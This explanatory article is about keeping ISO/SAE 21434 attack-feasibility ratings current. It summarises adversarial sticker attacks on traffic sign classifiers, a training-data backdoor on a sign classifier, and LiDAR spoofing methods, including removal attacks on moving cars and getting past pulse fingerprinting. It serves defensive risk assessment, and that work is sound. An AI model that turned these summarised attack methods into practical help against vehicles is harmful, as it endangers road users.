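# Keeping attack feasibility ratings current as attacks on machine learning in vehicles improve

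## What an attack feasibility rating is and why it has a date

An attack feasibility rating is a judgement of how easily someone could carry out a particular attack on a vehicle, on a four-level scale from very low to high. Vehicle makers and their suppliers assign these ratings while they design a car. They combine each rating with a judgement of how much harm the attack would do, and use the result to decide which risks to reduce and which to accept. The procedure comes from the standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021).

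Some of the parts that go through this procedure are machine learning (ML) components, which learn their behaviour from large sets of examples, whereas older components follow rules written by an engineer. Examples include software that finds pedestrians in camera images and software that finds other cars in data from LiDAR, a laser scanner. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that make ML models fail and defences against them, keep publishing new attacks. A rating that was correct when the maker recorded it can therefore be wrong a year later, when the car still has a decade or more of driving ahead.

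### A stop sign that reads as a speed limit

In traffic sign recognition, a camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a neural network finds the signs in each image and sorts them into classes such as "stop" or "speed limit 25". In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 leading car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of such cameras for at least 13 of them.

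In Europe, the sign reader also provides input to speed assistance, a compulsory system that warns a driver who exceeds the limit or gently slows the car. The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* gives July 2024 as the date from which every new car must have it. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in *Vehicle safety in Europe takes a giant leap forward* (2022) that the minimum rules let a carmaker rely on the camera alone, with no digital map of speed limits as a backup.

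An attacker can make a car's sign reader fail without touching the car, by using an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines this as an input whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with only a minimal alteration. A person can still see what it is. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier classified it as a Speed Limit 45 sign.

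The hard part was finding one pattern that works from many viewpoints, because an approaching car's camera captures the sign at every distance and a range of angles. The team photographed signs under varied conditions and added synthetic variants with different cropping and brightness. An optimisation program then searched for a single pattern that pushed the classifier towards the wrong class on average across all those images. It also penalised large changes and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the program alter the whole sign, noted where the changes were concentrated, and ran it again with a mask that confined the pattern to those places. They shaped the mask to look like graffiti, which drivers ignore.

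The stickers fooled the classifier in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They fooled a second classifier in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of video frames. The researchers built both classifiers themselves from standard designs, and neither came from a car on sale. Both classifiers also received pictures already cropped to the sign. A detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene, is a harder target.

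The effort an attack takes depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, such as the one with the stickers, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most feed it inputs and observe its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the adversarial example on a substitute model and uses it against the target, hoping that it causes the same error in both.

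Eykholt and colleagues defended their white-box setting by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of the model in a vehicle. Wang and colleagues consider the transfer attack the most realistic one against cars on sale, whose software is closed. Most of the published attacks they tried as transfer attacks failed.

### From asset to treatment

The standard calls the whole procedure threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. It starts by identifying what is worth protecting and ends with a decision about each risk. The sign reader serves as the example throughout.

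An **asset** is an object that has value and at least one property worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here the asset is the sign reading that the classifier passes to the rest of the car, and the property is integrity, meaning that the reading should match the sign. A **damage scenario** is an adverse consequence for a road user that involves the vehicle. For example, the car might fail to register a stop sign, drive through the junction and hit someone.

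A **threat scenario** is a potential cause of that damage, stated as the loss of the asset's property. For example, someone makes the classifier misread the sign. An **attack path** is the set of deliberate actions that would bring this about. The attacker might obtain a similar model, compute a pattern, print it and stick it on the sign. One threat scenario usually has several paths. The attacker could also cover the whole sign with a poster, or break into the car's internal network and forge the message that reports the sign.

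Analysts then rate the **impact** of the damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, with separate ratings for safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*). The safety levels come from ISO 26262, the older standard on functional safety. Analysts don't need an attack path for this step, so they can rate the impact as soon as the damage scenario is written.

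**Attack feasibility** belongs to the attack path, and each path gets its own rating. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example is to take the highest rating among them, since an attacker is free to choose the easiest way in. Impact and feasibility together give the **risk value**, a whole number from 1 to 5. A company may use its own formula for this or a matrix. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reprint the example matrix from the standard:

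| Impact | High feasibility | Medium feasibility | Low feasibility | Very low feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last step is **treatment**, in which the maker can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. A maker that shares a risk, or retains it based on certain assumptions, records the reasons in a cybersecurity claim.

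A single step in feasibility can decide which of these happens. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) write that, in their experience, a risk value of 3 is a common threshold for reducing a risk. A severe attack of very low feasibility has a risk value of 2, so under that threshold the company can leave it alone. If the feasibility is low instead, the value is 3 and the company has to reduce the risk.

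### The points behind the rating

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility. Its Annex G gives three example approaches, the most detailed of which measures attack potential, the effort an attack requires. The analyst picks a level for each of five factors and adds up the corresponding points.

Elapsed time is the time an attacker needs to find the vulnerability and to develop and carry out the attack. Specialist expertise is the skill involved: a proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, an expert also with the underlying algorithms, attack techniques and tools. Knowledge of the item depends on how closely the maker guards the necessary information. Window of opportunity covers the kind of access that the attacker must have, and for how long. Equipment runs from things an attacker already has to tools that someone must build for the purpose.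 Breier and Hou print these values:

| Factor | Levels, with points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
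| Equipment | standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

| Sum of points | Attack feasibility rating |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

The two scales run in opposite directions: more points mean more effort for the attacker, and so a lower feasibility.

Suppose a team examines a sticker attack on its sign reader. It judges that an expert (6) would need up to six months (17), using public information (0), easy access to a road sign (1) and standard equipment (0). These values add up to 24, so the feasibility is low. If the impact is severe, the risk value is 3.

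Anyone who takes the table from an older paper should check the first row. Abouelnaga and Jakobs, describing an earlier European method, give 10 points for up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17. With 10 points for that row, the same sticker attack would total 17 points, which is a medium rating and a risk value of 4.

Even in the current version, the score in that row rises by 13 points between one month and six months. The medium and low bands together span only 11 points, so a change in the estimated attack time alone can move an attack path from high to very low.

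The other two approaches in Annex G use fewer inputs. The attack-vector approach considers only where the attacker has to be. It rates network attacks high, adjacent-network attacks medium, local attacks low and physical attacks very low. The approach based on CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities, multiplies 8.22 by four numbers, for attack vector, attack complexity, required privileges and user interaction, and converts the product into one of the same four ratings. Neither approach includes the attacker's time or skill, so a new paper would rarely change their ratings, even if it made an attack faster or reduced the skill needed.

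The attack-potential approach also has critics. Breier and Hou cite industry complaints that it produces inconsistent results and that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways. Adding up the factors is also questionable for ML models. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, built a framework to measure the risk of attacks on models in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value could represent the attacker's effort. They used four values instead, which an analyst has to interpret one by one. The sum in Annex G is a convenient simplification, and analysts should not put too much weight on its precision.

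### Why the date matters

Two of the five factors, elapsed time and expertise, depend on the date of the rating. Elapsed time includes the time it takes to discover the weakness and work out the attack, and Breier and Hou point out that analysts judge it against the state of expert knowledge at the time of rating. The expertise an attacker needs depends on the same state of knowledge. Once someone has published a working method, the next attacker can skip the discovery and start from the published procedure, so the assessment of both factors changes even though the car has not.

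Breier and Hou write about attacks on chips, such as reading a key from a processor's power consumption. They leave out sensor spoofing because it needs its own interpretation. Their point about elapsed time and expertise also applies to spoofing, because Annex G defines these two factors the same way for every attack path. The number of points involved may well differ for a camera or a LiDAR.

Early research on road sign attacks shows how quickly a feasibility judgement can become outdated. Eykholt and colleagues mention experiments in which Lu and colleagues tried adversarial road signs on detectors and concluded that the detectors of the day could not be attacked. An analyst who read that result could reasonably have rated the path very low. But Eykholt and colleagues add in the same paper that they had since extended their sticker method to YOLO, a widely used detector. The earlier finding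 may have been correct for the attacks that Lu and colleagues tried, but it was weak evidence about whether other attacks would fail.

The remaining factors can change too. Specialized equipment gets cheaper, and confidential details leak or turn up in a dismantled car. A maker can look up or price these things, so it can notice such changes more easily than changes in what experts could work out in a month.

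Breier and Hou insist that analysts rate impact, unlike feasibility, from the consequence of an attack and never from the technique. A collision at a junction does the same harm whether the attacker spent two years on the stickers or downloaded the pattern that morning. Impact depends on what the car does with the sign reading. The European rules on speed assistance allow anything from a warning sound to automatic slowing, as long as the driver can override it, and the same misread sign matters less in a car that only beeps. A software update that lets the car brake on its own could therefore raise the impact. A new attack paper can change only the feasibility rating, which moves the threat scenario to another column of the risk matrix but leaves it in the same row.

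Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* that makers must update the TARA continuously for as long as the vehicle is in use, and regulators now expect this kind of work after approval. Yang and colleagues describe the TARA as still largely manual, with too few specialists to do it. Unger and colleagues note that most companies keep their risks in large tables that are tedious to revise and easy to get wrong. Companies with such tables have a strong incentive to treat a rating as finished.

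### Months, years and decades

New attack papers come out every few months, or more often. In the last four months of 2025, researchers released at least three on attacks against traffic sign recognition: *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) in September, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) in November and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) in December. For adversarial machine learning as a whole, NIST counted more than 11,354 papers on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024, or more than 250 a month. Most of those have nothing to do with vehicles, and many that do will not change any rating, but someone still has to find the papers that matter.

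Developing a car takes years, and under ISO/SAE 21434 the first risk assessment belongs to the concept phase, near the start. A rating can therefore be several years old before the first customer drives the car. The dates in European law give a rough idea of the pace of development, though they reflect politics as well as engineering. The regulation that made speed assistance compulsory dates from 2019, and it applied to new models from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024. Emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists became compulsory in all new cars and vans only in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), makers had more time for these features because they are technically more demanding.

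The car then stays in use for well over a decade, according to Breier and Hou, and American figures support this. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) gives 12.8 years as the average age of the 289 million light vehicles on US roads. These vehicles are still in use, so their average age when scrapped will be higher. Owners scrap about 4.5% of them each year, and at that rate a fleet of constant size would take some 22 years to replace itself. A car from 2017, the year Eykholt and colleagues put their stickers on a stop sign, was still almost five years younger than the average in 2025.

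## How new research changes the score

Under the attack-potential approach, a publication changes a rating only if it brings the total below 25, 20 or 14 points. Each of the five factors changes with a different kind of advance, and some advances lower the total by far more points than others.

### Which advances lower which factor

Elapsed time falls when someone publishes a working procedure, and falls further when they release the code. Annex G counts all of an attacker's work as one stretch of time. In the EU's certification scheme, smartcard evaluators instead use ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which separates "identification", the effort to create an attack and show that it works, from "exploitation", the effort to repeat it on another card. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, assumes that identification ends with a script of step-by-step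 instructions, which a different attacker then follows. A paper with working code is close to such a script, so the next attacker only has to fit the method to the target.

The expertise score depends on how complete the publication is. Under ENISA's definitions, an expert can implement a newly published attack from the paper or adapt a complex one to a new target. A proficient attacker can follow existing procedures and adjust parameters where the instructions explain how. A paper without code shortens the work but still requires an expert (6 points), while a released tool with a usable manual lets a proficient attacker carry out the attack (3 points). Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in self-driving vehicles and found that the security community in particular seldom released its code. At that time, many papers would have lowered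 the score for time but not the score for expertise.

The score for knowledge of the item falls when an attack no longer needs the model's internals. A white-box attack needs the weights, the numbers a network has learned, which a supplier may treat as confidential (7 points). A transfer attack does not need them, so the factor can drop to public (0 points). The lower score applies only if the attack works on the target, and most of those that Wang and colleagues tried against cars on sale did not.

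The points for knowledge can also disappear when someone extracts the model's weights. Breier and Hou note that physical side effects of a computation, such as power consumption, can expose a model's parameters. An attacker can buy a unit of the same type on the parts market and work on it without a time limit. Breier and Hou therefore rate knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information that nobody could recover from such a unit. If every car in a model line runs the same network, one extraction removes these points for the whole line.

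The window of opportunity widens, and its points fall, when an attack works from farther away, takes less time on site or succeeds against a moving car. If the attacker must secretly fix a device to the victim's car, the window may be difficult (10 points). A version that works from the pavement as the car drives past might be moderate (4) or easy (1). The level also depends on who the attacker is. Breier and Hou give an unlimited window (0) to an owner or an analyst with a spare unit, and a difficult one to a stranger who must remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed. A camera attack can involve both kinds of access, because the attacker develops the pattern at leisure on a bought camera and then must place it where the victim will drive. The attack path needs both steps, so the harder one should set the level.

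The equipment rating changes with the price and availability of tools. Breier and Hou put the price of tools for disturbing a chip's supply voltage at tens of US dollars, and of tools for electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred. ENISA sorts equipment mainly by purchase price and expects to revise its lists as computing power grows and tools become cheaper and easier to find. Attacks on camera models often need only ordinary equipment already, so their equipment rating has little room to change. Schröder and Breier ran a backdoor attack on a road sign classifier, manipulating training images so that the network learned to respond to a hidden pattern. The attack took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, including training the network. However, they manipulated half of the training set, so a real attacker's main obstacle would be access to the maker's data. The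 17 minutes are therefore a poor guide to elapsed time in the sense of Annex G.

The general method behind the automotive scale already allows for such changes. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for evaluating security products, evaluators who combine certified components must re-examine a known vulnerability if the attack potential it requires has fallen significantly, for instance because of new technology. Mailing lists and security bulletins are enough for the two lowest levels of vulnerability analysis, but for the three highest, evaluators must also search conference proceedings and university theses. Attacks on ML models usually appear first in academic papers, so a carmaker that followed only the bulletins would learn of many of them late.

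### How far one publication can move a rating

Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) up to six months (17), with restricted information (3), an unlimited window of opportunity (0) and standard equipment (0). The total is 26, so the feasibility is very low. A publication then cuts the time needed to no more than a month, which lowers the elapsed time score from 17 to 4. The other four factors stay the same, but the total falls to 13 and the feasibility rises to high, skipping the low and medium ratings.

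All other steps between neighbouring levels are much smaller. Moving the window of opportunity from difficult to moderate changes the total by 6 points. The largest steps in knowledge and equipment change it by 4, and the largest in expertise by 3. These smaller steps change the rating only if the total is already close to a boundary.

After the 13-point drop, the rating of a path that started at 25 or 26 points changes from very low to high. Paths that started at 27 to 32 points become medium, those at 33 to 37 become low, and those at 38 or more stay very low. A maker that has kept its totals can therefore work out in advance which of its very low ratings a single publication could change.

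In this invented example, an attacker wants to stick a printed patch on a parked trailer so that the object detector for a car's front camera misses the trailer. At first the attack requires the detector's weights. Then researchers publish a transfer method that works without them, and later another group releases code that a proficient attacker can run.

| State of research | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value if impact is severe |
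|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack needs the weights | 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 34 | Very low | 2 |
| Transfer method published | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Code released | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |

The transfer method doesn't change the rating, though it may well be the greater scientific achievement. It does reduce the margin. The attack path had 9 points to spare before it would leave the very low band, and now it has 2. A company that has recorded only the rating "very low" will not notice this change.

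The combination of events matters more than their order. If someone had released code for only the white-box attack, the sum would be 4+3+7+4+0=18, which gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. If the transfer method had come with detailed instructions but no code, an expert might still have finished within a month. The sum would then be 4+6+0+4+0=14, which is also medium but one point from high.

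### The first attacker and the follower

Breier and Hou worked out the same effect for attacks on vehicle chips. They compared a first attacker, who has to discover and develop the attack, with a follower, who repeats it from published material. Their four cases all concern chips without specific countermeasures:

| Hardware attack | First attacker, unlimited window | Follower, unlimited window | Follower, difficult window |
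|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4 (high) | 3 (high) | 13 (high) |
| Disturbing the supply voltage so that the chip skips an access check | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Recovering a key from the power consumption of a cipher | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Disturbing the check of start-up or update software with an electromagnetic pulse | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) | 21 (low) |

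Publication changes the score most when the main difficulty was working out how to do the attack. For the electromagnetic pulse, elapsed time falls from up to six months (17 points) to up to a week (1 point). Expertise stays at expert level, and someone repeating the attack still has to search for the right position and moment on each new target. The score for the open debug port barely changes, because there was little to discover.

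Breier and Hou derived these reference values from published attacks, and they expect other analysts to choose different levels in some cases. They recommend rating hardware attacks for the follower from the start. That policy has drawbacks, but the comparison is useful whether or not a maker adopts the policy.

In some ways the comparison fits ML even better than chips. Someone repeating a known attack on a chip must buy the equipment and search for the right spot on the chip. If the victim's car runs the same model for which researchers computed an adversarial patch, an attacker may need only the image file and a printer. ENISA concedes that its assumption of full sharing is a worst case, since rival criminal groups have little reason to share their methods with each other. Academic researchers, however, routinely publish theirs.

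Failed attempts also hinder an attacker less with a roadside patch than with fault injection. Breier and Hou count a fault that rarely succeeds as extra elapsed time, because the attacker has to keep trying. With a patch beside a busy road, every passing car is another attempt, so an attacker who does not care which car crashes can wait.

The main obstacle to using published attack results in a feasibility rating is that fooling a model does not necessarily make the car crash. Shen and colleagues point out that a detector can miss an object without affecting the vehicle. The object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking, or the tracking software, which follows objects from one image to the next, may compensate for the missed detection. They simulated attacks on stop sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector and for the whole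 vehicle differed considerably and often contradicted each other.

An attacker who reproduces the missed detection from a paper has not necessarily reproduced the damage scenario. The lower value for elapsed time applies only to the steps that the paper demonstrates. In the invented example, suppose that turning the missed trailer into a collision takes several more months. Elapsed time then stays at 17 even after the code is published, and the sum is 17+3+0+4+0=24. This gives a low feasibility rating and a risk value of 3, instead of the high rating and risk value of 5 in the table. Before lowering the time factor, analysts should check whether the researchers tested a complete vehicle or only a detector on recorded images.

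### The easiest path sets the rating

Under the standard's example rule, a threat with several attack paths takes the highest feasibility rating among them, or φ(t) = max φ(P), where φ is the feasibility rating and P runs over all paths that lead to threat t. A newly published path can therefore raise a threat's rating or leave it unchanged, but not lower it. Closing the easiest path can lower the rating only if no equally easy path remains.

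Closing one attack path can leave the risk unchanged, as Breier and Hou's model design for a gateway, the unit that passes messages between a car's internal networks, shows. The gateway holds a diagnostic secret shared by all vehicles of the type. An attacker can read it through an open debug port, which scores 3 points, or obtain it by disturbing the voltage or measuring the power consumption, which score 8 points each. Locking the port removes the easiest path, but the other two also count as high feasibility, so the risk value stays at 4. Breier and Hou treated the risk by removing the shared secret. A maker that retrains a detector to withstand one published patch may be in the same position if the retraining does not protect against a second patch that is just as easy to use.

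The rule also means that some research doesn't affect the rating. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a poster. A layman can do this in less than a day with standard equipment, and with an easy window of opportunity the total is 1 point. The threat's feasibility is already high, the highest rating, so no paper on adversarial stickers can raise it.

Breier and Hou let analysts set aside a harder attack path when an easier one "dominates" it, meaning that the easier path can cause every damage scenario the harder one can and doesn't need a higher level on any of the five factors. The poster meets the second requirement, but the first is open to argument. Drivers will notice a covered stop sign and report it, whereas a sticker that looks like graffiti might stay up for weeks. Analysts can therefore set the sticker attack aside if the damage scenario is one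 car running one stop sign, but they still need to rate it separately if the scenario involves many cars over a long period.

### Ratings that research cannot move

A rating based only on the attack vector does not change when an attack becomes faster, simpler or cheaper. It could change only if an advance let the attacker work from a different place, such as over a network instead of at the car.

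Breier and Hou show that attack paths requiring physical access always rate very low under the CVSS-based approach too. The formula multiplies a constant of 8.22 by four values. The value for physical access is 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556, so the score can never exceed 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 is rated very low. An advance that turned a complex physical attack into a simple one would raise the score from 0.52 to 0.91 without changing the rating.

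Breier and Hou also looked at ten successful published attacks on automotive components and implementations of automotive protocols. Each required physical access, so both approaches would still rate all ten as very low. Attacks on cameras and LiDAR are harder to classify because the attacker may never touch the car. If analysts treat such an attack as coming from an adjacent network, the attack-vector approach rates it medium, and later research will not change that rating either. The CVSS limit is then higher, at 2.84, and the score could rise if the attack became simpler, but CVSS has no input for months of work saved for the attacker.

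*A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* distinguishes base metrics, which describe the intrinsic qualities of a vulnerability, from temporal metrics, which describe what changes over time. The four numbers in the automotive formula are all base metrics. In *ACTISM*, Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024) observe that users seldom update CVSS scores after assigning them, and propose a procedure for vehicles that revises the scores as information about new threats comes in. Regular revision helps with vulnerabilities in connected software, such as the infotainment system on which they tried it, but it cannot help with a physical path, because every permitted combination of inputs gives the same rating.

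### Objections to a single sum

Schröder and Breier's measurements show why they rejected a single value. For the backdoor attack on the sign classifier, they recorded 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, a computing load (9% of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory), and a score for the damage. The first three measure the attacker's effort but have no common unit. Annex G converts everything into points, but the conversion rates are a convention. On its scale, increasing the time an attack takes from one month to six months adds 13 points, while requiring strictly confidential information adds 11.

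Because the points are added, an easy factor can also make up for a hard one. An attack path that needs strictly confidential information but scores zero on every other factor has 11 points and is therefore rated highly feasible, even if no outsider could obtain that information. The smartcard rules have a "not practical" level for such cases. It has no point value, and low scores on other factors cannot offset it.

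Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) made the complaint about inconsistent ratings, and the window of opportunity in particular, in *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment according to ISO/SAE 21434*. They drew on their first months of using the standard at a company that supplies carmakers directly, and suggested their own interpretations of it.

In the invented patch example, disagreement about the window of opportunity doesn't affect the feasibility rating at first. The sum is 31 if the window is rated easy and 40 if it is rated difficult, and both sums give a very low rating. Once the code is published, an easy window gives 8 points, a high rating and a risk value of 5, while a difficult one gives 17 points, a medium rating and a risk value of 4. Inconsistent judgements can therefore go unnoticed while an attack is hard and affect the rating only after research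 has made it easy.

Some of these faults come from the automotive table rather than from adding points together. In ENISA's smartcard table, one step in elapsed time changes the total by at most 3 points. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, lists the bands into which those totals fall, and the narrowest is 4 points wide. A single step in time therefore cannot move an attack across a whole band. In conference slides, CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, explained that smartcards had needed their own table because the state of the art was moving extremely quickly and powerful attacks were not necessarily costly. Both reasons apply to ML, and since ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a scale, a manufacturer could draw up a smoother one for its ML components.

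The score can also draw directly on published research. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) combines feasibility factors with success rates from a dataset of published attacks, selecting the entries that resemble the system under assessment. A new paper can then change the score as soon as someone adds it to the dataset. Shapira and colleagues tested the method, which is not specific to vehicles, on six applications, including an email security system. Success rates measured on a model alone would not necessarily hold in a car, because of the gap between component and vehicle that Shen and colleagues describe.

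One argument for adding the factors is that the risk matrix needs a single feasibility rating for each threat, so someone has to combine them, whether explicitly or by instinct. ENISA considers the distinction between identification and exploitation essential, but it still adds the two scores at the end because together they make up the complete attack.

The direction of a change is also more reliable than its size. If a publication lowers one or more factors and raises none, feasibility cannot fall on any scale that gives more points for more effort. Analysts who disagree about the weights can therefore still agree that a rating needs another look. To update the rating, they need the points recorded for each of the five factors. A team that kept only "very low" has to rate all five again, while a team that kept 17, 6, 7, 4 and 0 can change the one or two values that a new paper affects and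 recalculate the total.

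## LiDAR spoofing from 2015 to 2026

Researchers have been falsifying LiDAR measurements with lasers since 2015. They usually report how many false points they created, from how far away, and how fast the target was moving, so an analyst can track the feasibility of these attacks over more than a decade. Hiding a real object from a moving car has become much easier in that time, but inserting a convincing fake car into the LiDAR data works on far fewer sensors than the early papers suggested.

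### What a false laser return does

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. The light travels out and back, so the distance is d = c·Δt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay. A delay of 100 nanoseconds means the object is 15 metres away. The sensor repeats this at many angles, and an ML detector identifies cars and people in the resulting point cloud. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver at the right moment and is stronger than the true reflection, the sensor records a false distance. In an injection attack, enough false points in the right places make the detector report an object that isn't there. In a removal attack, the attacker displaces a real object's points so the detector no longer recognises it.

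To place a false point precisely, an attacker has to know when the sensor will fire next. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, call attacks that use this timing "synchronised". In an unsynchronised attack, the attacker sends so many pulses that some coincide with every measurement, and the affected points jump to random distances.

### From 10 points to more than 6,000

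Petit and colleagues carried out the first LiDAR spoofing attack in 2015 by sending the sensor's own pulses back to it. According to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, this produced at least 200 false points, but only in the direction of the attacker's device and farther from the car than the device.

In 2017, a team from KAIST, a South Korean university, overcame that restriction by placing points closer to the sensor than its own device, but it could place no more than 10, in a single line. The team also dazzled the sensor, which hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres square for less than four seconds. The Register's *Researchers blind autonomous cars by tricking LIDAR* (2017) noted that both attacks took place in a lab. It quoted the researchers as saying they were concerned because a car at 60 mph needs 55 metres for braking alone.

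Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, raised the number of spoofed points to about 100, of which 60 were stable. (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues give 60 in their text but about 20 in a figure. The original paper supports 60, and uses 20 and 40 only to model attackers with weaker equipment.) None of the patterns they first tried made Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, report an obstacle. With full access to the model, they then searched for patterns that exploit weaknesses in the detector, and succeeded in about 75% of attempts.

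A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) described an attack that no longer needed access to the model. A car just ahead normally returns about 2,000 points, but one half hidden behind another returns far fewer, and detectors still have to recognise it. The team found that detectors also accept such a sparse set of points as a car when nothing is blocking the view. The team could place up to 200 stable points, but 60 were enough to fool three detector designs in about 80% of attempts. In Annex G terms, the rating points for knowledge of the item could disappear within a year. However, both teams added their false points to recorded scans on a computer, and neither attacked a moving car.

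Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used better optics and electronics to place more than 6,000 points across a horizontal angle of more than 80 degrees. That is enough to imitate a whole car, so an attacker no longer has to exploit a weakness in the detector. It also undermines the two defences that Sun and colleagues had proposed, which had cut the success rate to 5.5% and 2.3% but assumed that an attacker could not produce enough points for a realistic car.

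### What newer sensors stopped

In February 2024, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues presented a study of nine LiDAR models at a conference, three from the first generation and six newer ones. Until then, research on controlled injection had relied almost entirely on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. The study found that precise pattern injection worked only on the VLP-16. It failed even on a slightly later Velodyne model, which fires two lasers at once, so an attacker can only move points in pairs.

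Five of the six newer models randomly vary the time between pulses. The manufacturers added this feature to stop neighbouring LiDARs from disturbing each other, but it also prevents an attacker from predicting the next pulse. False points then typically miss their intended positions by 1.5 to 110 metres, depending on the model. In simulations with five detectors, the success rate for a ghost car fell from 80–100% to an average of 16–34%. The result also depended on the detector's training data, as one of the five designs still reported the ghost in 90% and 100% of cases when the team trained it on two other datasets.

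The same team introduced an unsynchronised removal attack. Random timing gives much less protection against it because the attacker doesn't need to predict the sensor's timing. Outdoors, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds. In a driving simulator, Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 km/h ten times per setting. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, Apollo crashed every time, with both the VLP-16 and a newer sensor that randomises its timing.

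Apollo never crashed with another newer sensor, the Hesai XT32. This sensor uses pulse fingerprinting. It appears to send pulses in pairs and to accept a reflection only if the gap between the two pulses matches.

### From the laboratory to the road

At the start of 2024, the main obstacle to LiDAR spoofing was aiming at a moving car. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues wrote in *Towards Practical LiDAR Spoofing Attack against Vehicles Driving at Cruising Speeds* that the best attack of the time worked only at 5 km/h or less. A year later, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. Keio University (2025) announced the result on 25 February as a world first.

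The team tested the attack on a private road, with a human driving and a pedestrian standing beside the lane. It made four runs at each of six speeds and checked whether a detector would have reported the pedestrian. At 60 km/h, with a newer sensor that randomises its timing, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, which the team gives as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. The attack worked no worse at high speed than at low speed. At 60 to 70 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about a quarter of the time even without an attack, so the 100% success rate there overstates the attack's effect.

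The team also found a way around fingerprinting. In stationary tests, a modified attack removed 96% of the points in the targeted area from the XT32, the sensor model that had prevented every simulated crash, and hid a car 12 metres away with a 98% success rate. On the road at 60 km/h, with a different fingerprinted sensor, the attack always hid the pedestrian beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres it succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of cases at that distance even without an attack. The road test therefore gives no evidence that the modified attack works at the distance where the car must brake.

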